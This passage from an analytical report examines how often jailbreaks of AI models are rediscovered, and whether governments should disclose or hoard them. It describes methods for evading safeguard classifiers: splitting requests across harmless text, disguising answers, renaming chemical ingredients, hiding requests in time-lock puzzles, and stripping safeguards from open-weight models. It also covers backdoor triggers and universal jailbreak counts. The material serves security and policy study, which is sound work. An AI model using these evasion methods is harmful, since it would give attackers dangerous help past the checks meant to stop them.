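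A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two families of attack that got past a pair of such classifiers. In the first, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a longer harmless text, and the model puts them back together. In the second, the model disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Neither classifier received the message and the reply together, so more training examples alone would probably not have solved the problem. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the reply together with the message.

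Getting past a filter in this way gives the attacker worse answers, because the model has to do extra work to decode the question or disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

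The new classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair, so its developers looked for ways to reduce the amount. In the final version, a linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the chat model's internal activity as the model writes each token, which takes almost no extra computing. The probe passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the traffic, to a separate classifier for a closer look. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

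| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

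Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. The one serious jailbreak they found took 30 hours to find and failed on at least one of the eight questions. In a month of real traffic, this version would have refused about one request in 2,000.

The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and testers would find one or none about one time in nine by chance alone. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, where the old rate would give about 19, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference. But the systems protected different chat models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards over time. The bounty hunters were also not the strongest possible attackers. Experts outside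 the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier in front, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

These filters have therefore made attacks harder in general, which retraining the chat model rarely did, but only within one narrow subject. Most people never ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a strict filter on that topic affects few of them. Even there, Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Filtering is harder for the homework tutor, because a good hint and a forbidden answer can differ by one line of working, and nearly every message is near that boundary.

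### How long a fix takes

Google excludes jailbreaks from the programme that pays people for reporting flaws in its AI products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company saying that such a programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", which users can report through the products themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another of Google's reasons, that fixing these issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

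The two sides seem to mean different repairs. The results of Peng and colleagues support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on repairs for a single family of jailbreaks, since generating a thousand variants and retraining a small classifier is not a long-term project. Google's statement is more accurate about the property that makes new families possible. Anthropic needed a new design to deal with two families that its first classifiers missed, and it published that design a year after the first one. Experts still found universal jailbreaks for one version of the new design. A developer can therefore honestly promise to block a reported jailbreak within days and also say that it doesn't know when jailbreaks of that kind will stop.

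Both sides also have interests at stake. A bounty for jailbreaks would bring Google many reports to check and pay for. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had his reports ignored. Neither side gives measured repair times. Ozment could use public bulletins to count the days between report and patch for Microsoft's flaws, but jailbreaks have no comparable record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish repair times for each model. They say developers set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on a report at all.

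They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can mark an answer as unsafe with a thumbs-down button, but the form has no place to describe the method that produced the answer, and Google does not confirm receiving the report. Even if retraining a classifier takes only a day, the repair will be slow when nobody reads the report.

### A limit from cryptography

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to keep messages unreadable until a later time. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a long calculation that can't be done in parallel.

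The standard puzzle uses repeated squaring. For example, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 at each step. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 has a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power of 1,024, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. When the divisor has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find its factors, and the puzzle's maker can choose how many squarings the solver will need.

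In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking message. Writing a message involves many choices between words that would do equally well, and the attacker uses the puzzle to make these choices. Because the puzzle looks like random data, the message looks like any other. The model recovers the choices from the text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect the request. Blocking every message the filter can't interpret wouldn't help, because this one makes sense as ordinary text.

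The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues think this is realistic, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. Finally, it assumes that the filter works from outside the model, without access to the model's parameters. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activity, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

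The main limitation is that the theorem proves such models exist without showing that today's chatbots are among them. A model would have to recover hidden word choices and solve the puzzle, and Ball and colleagues call the behaviour of the models they construct contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum through a flaw that people had considered an unlikely special case. A milder form of the problem already exists in ordinary chatbots, since a filter built on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have had trouble judging the encoded requests that GPT-4 could read.

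Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They say that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter for answers is trivial to build. Instructions for making a weapon fall somewhere between these two cases. Together, the theorems rule out a general guarantee that outside filters will work, but they do not predict how often a particular filter will fail against real attackers.

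### Copies that the developer can't reach

Filters, logs and bans all require the developer to control the computers that run the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and leave out the safeguard classifier, which is a separate program. The developer receives no messages from these copies, so it has nothing to monitor and no accounts to close. It can release a better version but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

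Unpatched software also stays in use for years, but its owner is usually the one at risk and so has a reason to update. Someone who wants an open-weight model's help with a crime controls their own copy and benefits from leaving it unpatched. Fixes can fail to spread even when nobody has bad intentions, as may have happened with the privately tuned KataGo network.

Refusal training changes a model's parameters, so its effects come with the download, but the new owner can remove them with further training. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive this. One method is unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose specific dangerous knowledge. Clymer and colleagues note that unlearning can be much cheaper than training a new model on cleaner data, but that researchers have found ways around the current methods. Developers can instead remove dangerous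 texts from the data before training, so that the model never learns them. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues still called it an open question how well this works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has harmless uses.

Later that year, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave a partly encouraging answer in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. To simulate an attack, they then trained these models further on up to 300 million tokens of such texts. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and their other abilities did not suffer noticeably. However, they could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example from a web search. The models were also small, and an attacker with more data and computing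 power could continue the training.

Removing data from the training set also can't fix a model after its release. The developer has to choose which dangerous subjects to remove before training starts, and if it misses one, it can only correct the mistake by training a new model, which nobody has to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, still listed among the particular risks of open-weight models that their safeguards are easily removed and that they can't be recalled.

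Unlike criminals with a downloaded chatbot, the owners of vehicles and weapons want the repair, but it takes longer to reach them. A car has to recognise a road sign at once, even where it has no connection, so the network runs on a computer in the car. An attacker can alter the sign instead of sending a message, which leaves the manufacturer with no account to ban. The manufacturer could add a program that checks for suspicious images, but Carlini and Wagner defeated published detectors of this kind. Otherwise it has to retrain the network, and adversarial training can reduce its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The manufacturer would have to check that the repair hadn't made the car worse at recognising pedestrians, and then install the update in every car.

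Weapons probably take even longer to patch. Some operate for long periods without a network connection, and armed forces will probably want to test a changed targeting system before using it in combat. Manufacturers and armed forces rarely publish how long such repairs take, so these delays are inferred from how the systems work. If an adversarial example fools the neural network in a missile, the missiles already in storage will keep that weakness until someone updates them one by one.

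## How an independent party arrives at the same weakness

A repair protects users only from people whose attack it stops. A rival with a different attack can still use it, however quickly the repair was made. An official deciding whether to report a weakness therefore has to consider how likely a rival is to find the same weakness and what else the rival might find.

### The same flaw, or another that works as well

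Suppose Ada gets the homework tutor to do her worksheet by asking for a story. Ben, at another school, has never heard of Ada but asks for a play. Clara gives the tutor deliberately wrong answers and asks it to correct them. When the developer retrains its safeguard classifier on stories and plays about worksheets, Ada's and Ben's methods stop working, but Clara still gets her answers.

Ben made an exact rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw. Clara made an equivalent discovery, in which a second party finds a different flaw that gives the same result. If a teacher reports Ada's trick, Ben can no longer use it either, but Clara can still use hers.

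Two people who each find a software flaw can compare lines of code to see whether they found the same one. With a model, they can instead treat two attacks as using the same flaw if a patch for one also stops the other. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly this test to ordinary software bugs, counting two reports as a match if fixing the cause of either would also fix the other.

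With models, the answer depends on how broad the patch is. If the developer had blocked only Ada's exact message, Ben's play would have kept working, and his discovery would have been an equivalent one. By this test, KataGo's ring attacks were different flaws because retraining against one did not stop the next, even though a Go player would call them all the same trick.

Equivalent discovery also happens in software. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, imagines that the NSA learns through espionage about a flaw that China exploits with a cyberweapon. If the NSA discloses the flaw, China could switch to another one that the NSA doesn't know about. The VEP charter's criteria include how likely hostile parties are to find the flaw under review, which covers only exact rediscovery.

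### Attacks that carry over between models

A rival may find a weakness in a model without ever testing that model, because an attack built on one model can also work on another. This is called transfer. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that pictures altered to fool one image classifier often fool another, even one of a different type. A year later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that the boundaries between categories in one classifier often lie close to those in another trained for the same task, so a change that pushes a picture over one boundary tends to push it over the other. Work by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that transfer happens because networks trained on similar pictures learn many of the same fragile features.

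Jailbreaks transfer too, though less predictably. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from three developers. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each combination from every model. Another language model scored how much harmful help each answer gave, from 0 to 1.

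They also measured how similarly the models represent text. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and used its internal activity to find, for each prompt, the hundred others that the model treated as most similar. Two models count as similar if their lists overlap a lot. For highly similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared jailbreaks.

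This correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless questions. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the newly trained model then worked better on the model that had supplied the answers, even though the training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests. This is fairly good evidence that shared representations cause some of the transfer.

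Two parties who practise on the same free model can therefore arrive at the same attack on a third model that neither can inspect. It is less clear how often this happens with the leading hosted models, because the largest models in the experiment had 70 billion parameters and none had a safeguard classifier in front of it.

### Public techniques and shared tools

Angell and colleagues took their 33 strategies from a public benchmark, and any tester can do the same. Thirty-three strategies make 528 pairs and 5,456 groups of three. Many of these combinations make no sense, and the order can matter, but a well-equipped team could test every pair. If a government's jailbreak combines two published strategies, another competent team will probably find it eventually.

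Automated search also leads people to the same flaws, because many of them run the same tools. Paina and colleagues measured this for ordinary bugs, most of them unrelated to security. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood in January 2025, listed 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months, and had AI models search the old code. For the typical type of bug, the bugs found in two runs of the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' list.

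Models from different companies tend to find and miss the same bugs. Other models found 87% of the listed bugs that Luna found in all nine runs, compared with 5% of those Luna never found. A rival with a different AI tool will therefore find many of the same easy bugs and miss many of the same hard ones.

Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for jailbreaks. Programs that search for jailbreaks often use language models to write and revise the attacks, so their users may well converge in a similar way. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports an automated search for weaknesses in AI agents across 18 settings. The families of weaknesses found in two settings overlapped by about a third on average. Because this figure comes from one search system run on different targets, it is better evidence of how weaknesses transfer between targets than of how often rivals studying the same target find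 the same weakness.

### More attempts

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same message can fail nine times and work the tenth. Angell and colleagues therefore distinguished a jailbreak's strength (its average score over ten answers) from its success (the best score of the ten). If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 but the success is 0.9, and success is what matters to someone who needs a single good answer.

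The formula used to convert yearly rediscovery rates into five-year rates also applies to repeated attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred, and more than 99% after 500. A patient rival can therefore find a weakness even if it looks too unreliable to matter in a short test.

The formula becomes too optimistic when some targets are much harder than others. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 software security flaws that AISLE's AI system had already found. The researchers, who work for AISLE, told the models which files to examine, so the task was easier than a real search. The best model found roughly 50 flaws in one pass and 65 in four. If all 95 had been equally easy to find, four passes at that rate would have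 found about 90.

Repeated passes still helped every model, adding about 12 to 20 flaws. Using different models helped slightly more. One pass by each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the best one. Forty passes by all ten models, with the same set-up, missed 11 flaws. A rival who repeats the same search will soon find most of the flaws that search can reveal, and will then need a different method to find more.

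### Sparse or dense

Schneier, who later worked with Herr on the count of duplicate bug reports, wrote in 2014 that whether to disclose or stockpile software flaws depends on how many there are. If flaws are sparse, each repair makes the product noticeably safer and may remove a flaw that a rival could have used. If they are plentiful, the United States and China will mostly find different ones, so repairing those the United States finds barely reduces the number China can use. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others, and that when one person finds a flaw, somebody else often has just found it or soon will. He therefore still wanted the government to disclose nearly all the flaws it found.

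In *The Undiscovered* (2015), Dan Geer, a security researcher who writes about measuring risk, compares fixing one flaw out of six, which is a real improvement, with fixing one out of six thousand, which nobody would notice. Geer believed that flaws were scarce enough for the American government to buy up. He proposed on the mailing list Dailydave that it offer ten times any competing bid and then publish everything it bought. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues instead that deployed modern software always has more flaws left to find, in which case the government could buy flaws forever without cornering the market.

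AI tools revived the question in 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each release of the Linux kernel rose to nearly 2,000, after several years at about 500. Aggarwal and Singh conclude in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* that flaws were always dense and that people lacked the means to find them. Both work for HackerOne, a company that sells help with managing vulnerability reports, and their worked example of a dense product uses invented numbers. The kernel figures show that many flaws had gone undiscovered, but not how many remain.

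According to the Linux kernel documentation, several researchers tend to find the same AI-detected bugs at once, "often on the same day". This can happen even when there are many flaws to find, if the tools all find the same easy ones first.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists have a method for estimating how many frogs live in a pond without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second group. If a tenth of the second group carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Geer suggested that independent security teams could use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of flaws in a product. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the numbers that the two teams find and *m* as the number they both find, the estimated total is

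*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a government team finds 40 flaws and a rival finds 30. The overlap determines whether the product has few flaws or many.

| | 2 in common | 20 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated total | 600 | 60 |
| Chance that the rival has a given flaw from the government's list | 5% | 50% |
| Rival's flaws that still work after the developer fixes all 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Flaws that neither team has found | 532 | 10 |

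If there are 600 equally findable flaws, the government can be 95% sure that the rival doesn't have a particular one, which is a good argument for secrecy if the government wants to use that flaw. But the rival has 30 flaws, so it certainly has a working attack, and it loses only two of the 30 if the government discloses its whole list. If there are only 60 flaws, disclosure removes two-thirds of the rival's, and another round or two of searching and fixing might remove the rest.

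Two matches are too few for a reliable estimate. If chance had produced one match instead of two, the formula would give 1,200 flaws, and with four matches it would give 300. Geer recommends adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which lowers the estimate from 600 to about 423. With 20 matches, the correction would hardly change the estimate.

For jailbreaks, the estimate also depends on what counts as one weakness. Suppose the government's 40 finds and the rival's 30 are attack messages, and only two match closely enough to count as the same. The chance of rediscovery is then 2 in 40, or 5%. If a reviewer instead groups the same messages into families, the government might have 12 and the rival 10, with 8 in common. The formula then estimates 15 families in total, and the rival has found 8 of the government's 12, or 67%. The 5% figure applies if the developer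 can only block individual messages, and the 67% figure applies if it can block whole families.

### When some flaws are easier to find

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is the assumption security flaws most obviously violate. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones. The government and the rival each find 10 of the easy flaws, with five in common on average. The government also finds 30 hard flaws and the rival finds 20, with 0.6 in common on average. Their totals are again 40 and 30, but they now share about 5.6 flaws, so the formula estimates that the product has about 214 flaws instead of the true 1,020.

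The average chance of rediscovery is just as misleading. The rival has 14% of the government's flaws overall, but half of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones. An official who applied the 14% to every flaw would keep too many easy flaws and worry too much about the hard ones.

Geer relays a remedy that Vander Wiel and Votta proposed in 1993 for reviews of software designs, which is to sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate the number in each group separately. This works only if the teams find some of the same flaws in every group. In the example, they would have no hard flaws in common more than half the time, and the formula would then divide by zero for the flaws that a government would most like to keep.

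Recent tests of AI tools show that some real flaws are harder to find than others. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into products such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best four models each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If their misses had been independent, those four together would have missed about one flaw, but all eight together missed 23.

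Simecek and colleagues saw the same pattern among the 95 flaws they studied. Every model found 21 of them, including 18 in programs written in JavaScript or PHP, languages common on websites. Nine of the 11 flaws that no model found were in C, the language of most of the Linux kernel. Ablon and Bogart had found no type of flaw that reliably stayed secret longer, so this pattern may be a useful clue for officials, although it comes from eight projects and cheap models.

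The error can also go the other way. If two parties search in different ways, they have fewer flaws in common than chance would predict, and the estimate of the total comes out too high. Figures from Paina and colleagues show both effects on the same code. A Luna run reported 2,774 bugs on average, and another run repeated about 57% of them, which implies a total of about 4,900. The same runs found only 7.6% of the bugs that the maintainers fixed, which implies about 36,500. Neither total is reliable, and some of the reported bugs were not real. But a government testing whether others will find its secret flaws needs to know how its particular rival searches, because running its own AI tool twice will give a high rate of rediscovery, while comparing its list with human reports will give a low one.

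Paina and colleagues found that their results fitted well with a statistical model in which most runs report the same small, stable set of bugs, and there is an endless supply of rare ones. Fixing the common bugs would stop many casual finders, but a determined rival could keep finding rare ones. AI model weaknesses may follow the same pattern, with a few well-known families that most testers try and many unusual ones, but the evidence so far comes from software.

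### What makes a second discovery less likely

Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, used the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for flaws that the agency believes others can't find. Some model weaknesses may qualify.

Secret information about the model gives its holder a head start. Someone with the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input do the most damage, while an outsider has to test many inputs or practise on a similar model. How much this helps depends on the weakness. A weakness that exists only in one set of parameters may be nearly impossible to find from outside, but one that comes from the training data may also exist in a free model that anybody can study. Experiments by Angell and colleagues show that outsiders can make such a model more similar to the target.

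Differences between safeguard classifiers also limit transfer. An attack on a hosted model usually has to get past these classifiers as well as the model's own training, and developers design their classifiers differently. For example, the bug in the code around Anthropic's classifier would not have helped an attacker against a company with different code. These differences make a rival who tests one company's chatbot less likely to happen to find an attack that works on another's, but they don't hinder a rival who tests the same chatbot as the government.

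Some attacks need rare skills. Geer (2019) cites security specialist Dave Aitel's argument that flaws suitable for weapons are common but people who can turn them into weapons are scarce. With jailbreaks, the scarce skill may be judging the answer. A tester who knows no chemistry can't tell a useful answer about a chemical weapon from a confident but wrong one, and so may not know that an attack has worked. Skills can also become less scarce. Simecek and colleagues found the flaws in their study again using only small, cheap models.

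The best candidate for a real NOBUS weakness is the secret trigger of a planted backdoor. If the trigger is four words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 300,000 years. This assumes that only the exact phrase works, but some models may also respond to similar phrases. A rival could also learn the trigger by stealing it, finding the poisoned examples in the training data, or noticing a message that used it.

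The party that plants a trigger phrase in a model can be almost certain that nobody will rediscover the exact phrase. Equivalent discovery is more likely, because a model with a backdoor is usually also open to ordinary jailbreaks, and a rival who only wants the harmful answers can use those instead.

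## What bounties, competitions and government tests show about rediscovery of jailbreaks

Ozment could count software flaws with two finders because Microsoft's bulletins named the people who reported them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for jailbreaks or other weaknesses in AI models, though a developer may have an unpublished one. The public evidence comes from tests that companies, governments and non-profits ran for another purpose, usually to find out how hard a model is to break. Some of these tests still give an idea of how often separate testers find the same trick, or different tricks that have the same effect.

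### What a count would need

Counting how often jailbreaks are rediscovered would require the date of each find and each fix. Once a developer fixes a jailbreak, anyone who tries it later fails and has nothing to report. Herr and colleagues had this problem with browsers, where duplicate reports stopped once the patch was out. It would be worse for hosted models, because a developer can change a classifier within days. Without the dates, a low number of duplicates could mean that jailbreaks are hard to rediscover, or only that the developer fixed them quickly.

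Somebody also has to decide when two reports describe the same jailbreak. A developer could keep every attack it receives and rerun them all after each update, to see which other attacks a patch has stopped. Outsiders can't do this, so they have to compare descriptions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, treat a jailbreak as a combination of techniques and measure how far two combinations overlap:

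overlap = number of techniques in both ÷ number of techniques in either

Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between jailbreaks to avoid counting near-copies as separate finds. Suppose two pupils each ask the homework tutor for a story and claim to be a teacher, but one writes in French and the other asks for the reply as a table. They share two of the four techniques used between them, an overlap of 0.5. Ten equally reliable jailbreaks count as ten if they have nothing in common, but as only about 1.8 if every pair overlaps by 0.5.

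*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks more broadly. It uses fixed rules to sort them by how they work, and puts role play and ready-made templates in one category. In its tests on eight open-weight models, eleven known attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The benchmark doesn't measure rediscovery, but its categories could be used to match reports by family.

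For an equities review, the count would have to include private finds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers. The team found attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. A developer that compared the dates of those reports with those from its bounty programme would learn how often outsiders find what a government has already found, which is very close to the number a reviewer wants.

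Contracts help keep such records private. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks both bind participants to secrecy, and Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A tester whose jailbreak works on two companies' models may not be free to tell the second company. Developers may also worry that a record of known jailbreaks would help someone sue them for negligence. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the Carnegie Mellon centre that already coordinates software disclosures. Such a centre could count duplicate reports if developers take part.

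At least one privately discovered jailbreak seems to have a public match. In September 2025 a safety researcher adapted a prompt he had written for generating research data, and within two or three hours it worked as a universal jailbreak on a leading model. He didn't publish it, but a jailbreaker known as Pliny separately developed and published a prompt that also presented harmful requests as work on an artificial dataset. The researcher later found that earlier papers had described every technique in his prompt, so both could have built on the same public material. This looks like exact rediscovery of an attack family, although nobody has reported whether a patch for one prompt would stop the other.

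### Many testers, one target

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers are useful evidence on rediscovery because many people worked on the same problem. In the first bounty, none of the roughly 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues list many approaches, including role play, encodings, gradual escalation and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, but the best reports mostly relied on just two, rewording requests to seem innocent and eliciting very long answers.

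That is some evidence that different people rediscover the same families of jailbreak. However, both approaches succeeded largely by exploiting the automatic grading. Testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try again, so the same feedback guided all of them. A criminal gets no such feedback and might settle on a different approach.

None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that circulate online, although these still worked on models without classifiers. A rival who only copied published prompts would therefore have failed against this system.

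Success also depended on the question. More than 30 reports got a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest one, but only four did for the hardest. These counts bear on equivalent discovery because they include reports regardless of the method used. If a government had found a way to get the easiest answer, many others would have found one too, even allowing for testers who sent in several reports. Very few others might have found a way to get the hardest. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no tester got more than six of the ten answers across all their reports.

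In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline case. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no single method that qualified as universal.

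If the four had finished at random times during the week, the chance of all of them finishing in the last two days would have been less than 1%. They probably finished close together because the contest gave everyone the same questions on the same day, and the prizes announced on the third day may have encouraged people to keep going. A spy agency and its rivals are in a similar position when a company releases a new model. On this evidence, if an agency needs five or six days to get what it wants from the model, its rivals could get the same thing within a day or two of it.

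The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of blocking new methods as they appeared. The result is also evidence of equivalent discovery only, because Anthropic doesn't say which strategies each of the four winners used. It lists codes, role play and replacing dangerous terms with harmless words among the most successful.

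Word replacement turned up again in a later bounty round, against a similar pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe testers who had the model call chemical ingredients food flavourings. The records don't show whether these testers found the technique themselves or had read about it, since it was already public from the contest. For a government with a secret jailbreak, only independent discovery would count as rediscovery.

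The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks found in each test. In the bounty rounds, a jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System under attack | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, first bounty | About 4,700 hours | 0 |
| Public contest, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | 1, plus 1 borderline |
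| Separate classifiers for message and reply | 695,000 attempts | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 attempts | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 attempts | 0 in the bounty; outside experts found some |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 attempts | 0 |

The drop from four successful attacks to one is weak evidence that the single classifier is harder to break, because it also faced about a third as many attempts. The success rates were 0.6 per 100,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 0.4 against the single one. The finders of the four attacks on the separate classifiers estimated that each took 27 hours on average. That average excludes people who worked as long and found nothing.

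Only the outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the system with a small classifier in front, which makes it the most interesting case for a government. A skilled government team could therefore hold a jailbreak that hundreds of motivated amateurs would miss, but it could be much less confident that another government's team would miss it too.

### What government testers can break

UK AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested over two years, but it reports that certain safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. Anthropic's rounds broadly support this, though the times do not rise steadily. The one universal jailbreak against the single classifier took 100 hours, compared with the earlier average of 27. In the next round, serious jailbreaks that fell short of universal took 33 hours on average.

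If one team always succeeds, there is good reason to expect equivalent discovery, meaning that another team of similar skill would also succeed, though not necessarily with the same jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the institute made public in 2026, shows how much the chances of these two outcomes can differ. It is an automated search for text that an attacker can put before a question to get it past the classifiers, and it needs no access to the model's inner workings.

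Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran this search against the classifiers on Anthropic's models. A single run produced 135 different pieces of text. When the researchers chose one at random for each of 25 harmful questions, between 92% and 100% of the questions got past the classifier, depending on the model. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they could search freely, whereas an outsider would have to send many suspicious messages from accounts that the developer can suspend.

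If two outsiders succeeded with the search, each would have a working jailbreak, but the two jailbreaks would probably have no text in common. They count as the same discovery only if the developer can make the search itself fail.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks from 67 techniques

*AI Security Leaderboard*, which Gleave wrote with Timm and others at FAR.AI, found "tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

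Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, public code and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by placing it in an unfinished document that the model has to complete. The others change the setting, encode the text or add a follow-up question. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

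They ran every combination on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half the requests in a subject went on to 24 new ones, and those that passed went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one subject, so a "universal" jailbreak here doesn't necessarily work on everything.

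| Model, July 2026 | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

For the first two models, it is close to certain that others would find an equivalent jailbreak, so a government that kept one secret would protect almost nothing. Someone who tried 100 random combinations would have a better than 99% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about an 84% chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per find was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

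The rate of rediscovery depends on how similar two jailbreaks must be to count as a match. If a government and a rival each tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random from 100 million, the chance that they had any in common would be only about 1%. But each would test about 43 combinations built on each of the 23 main techniques. If sharing a main technique counts as a match, the rival would have tested a match for every combination on the government's list.

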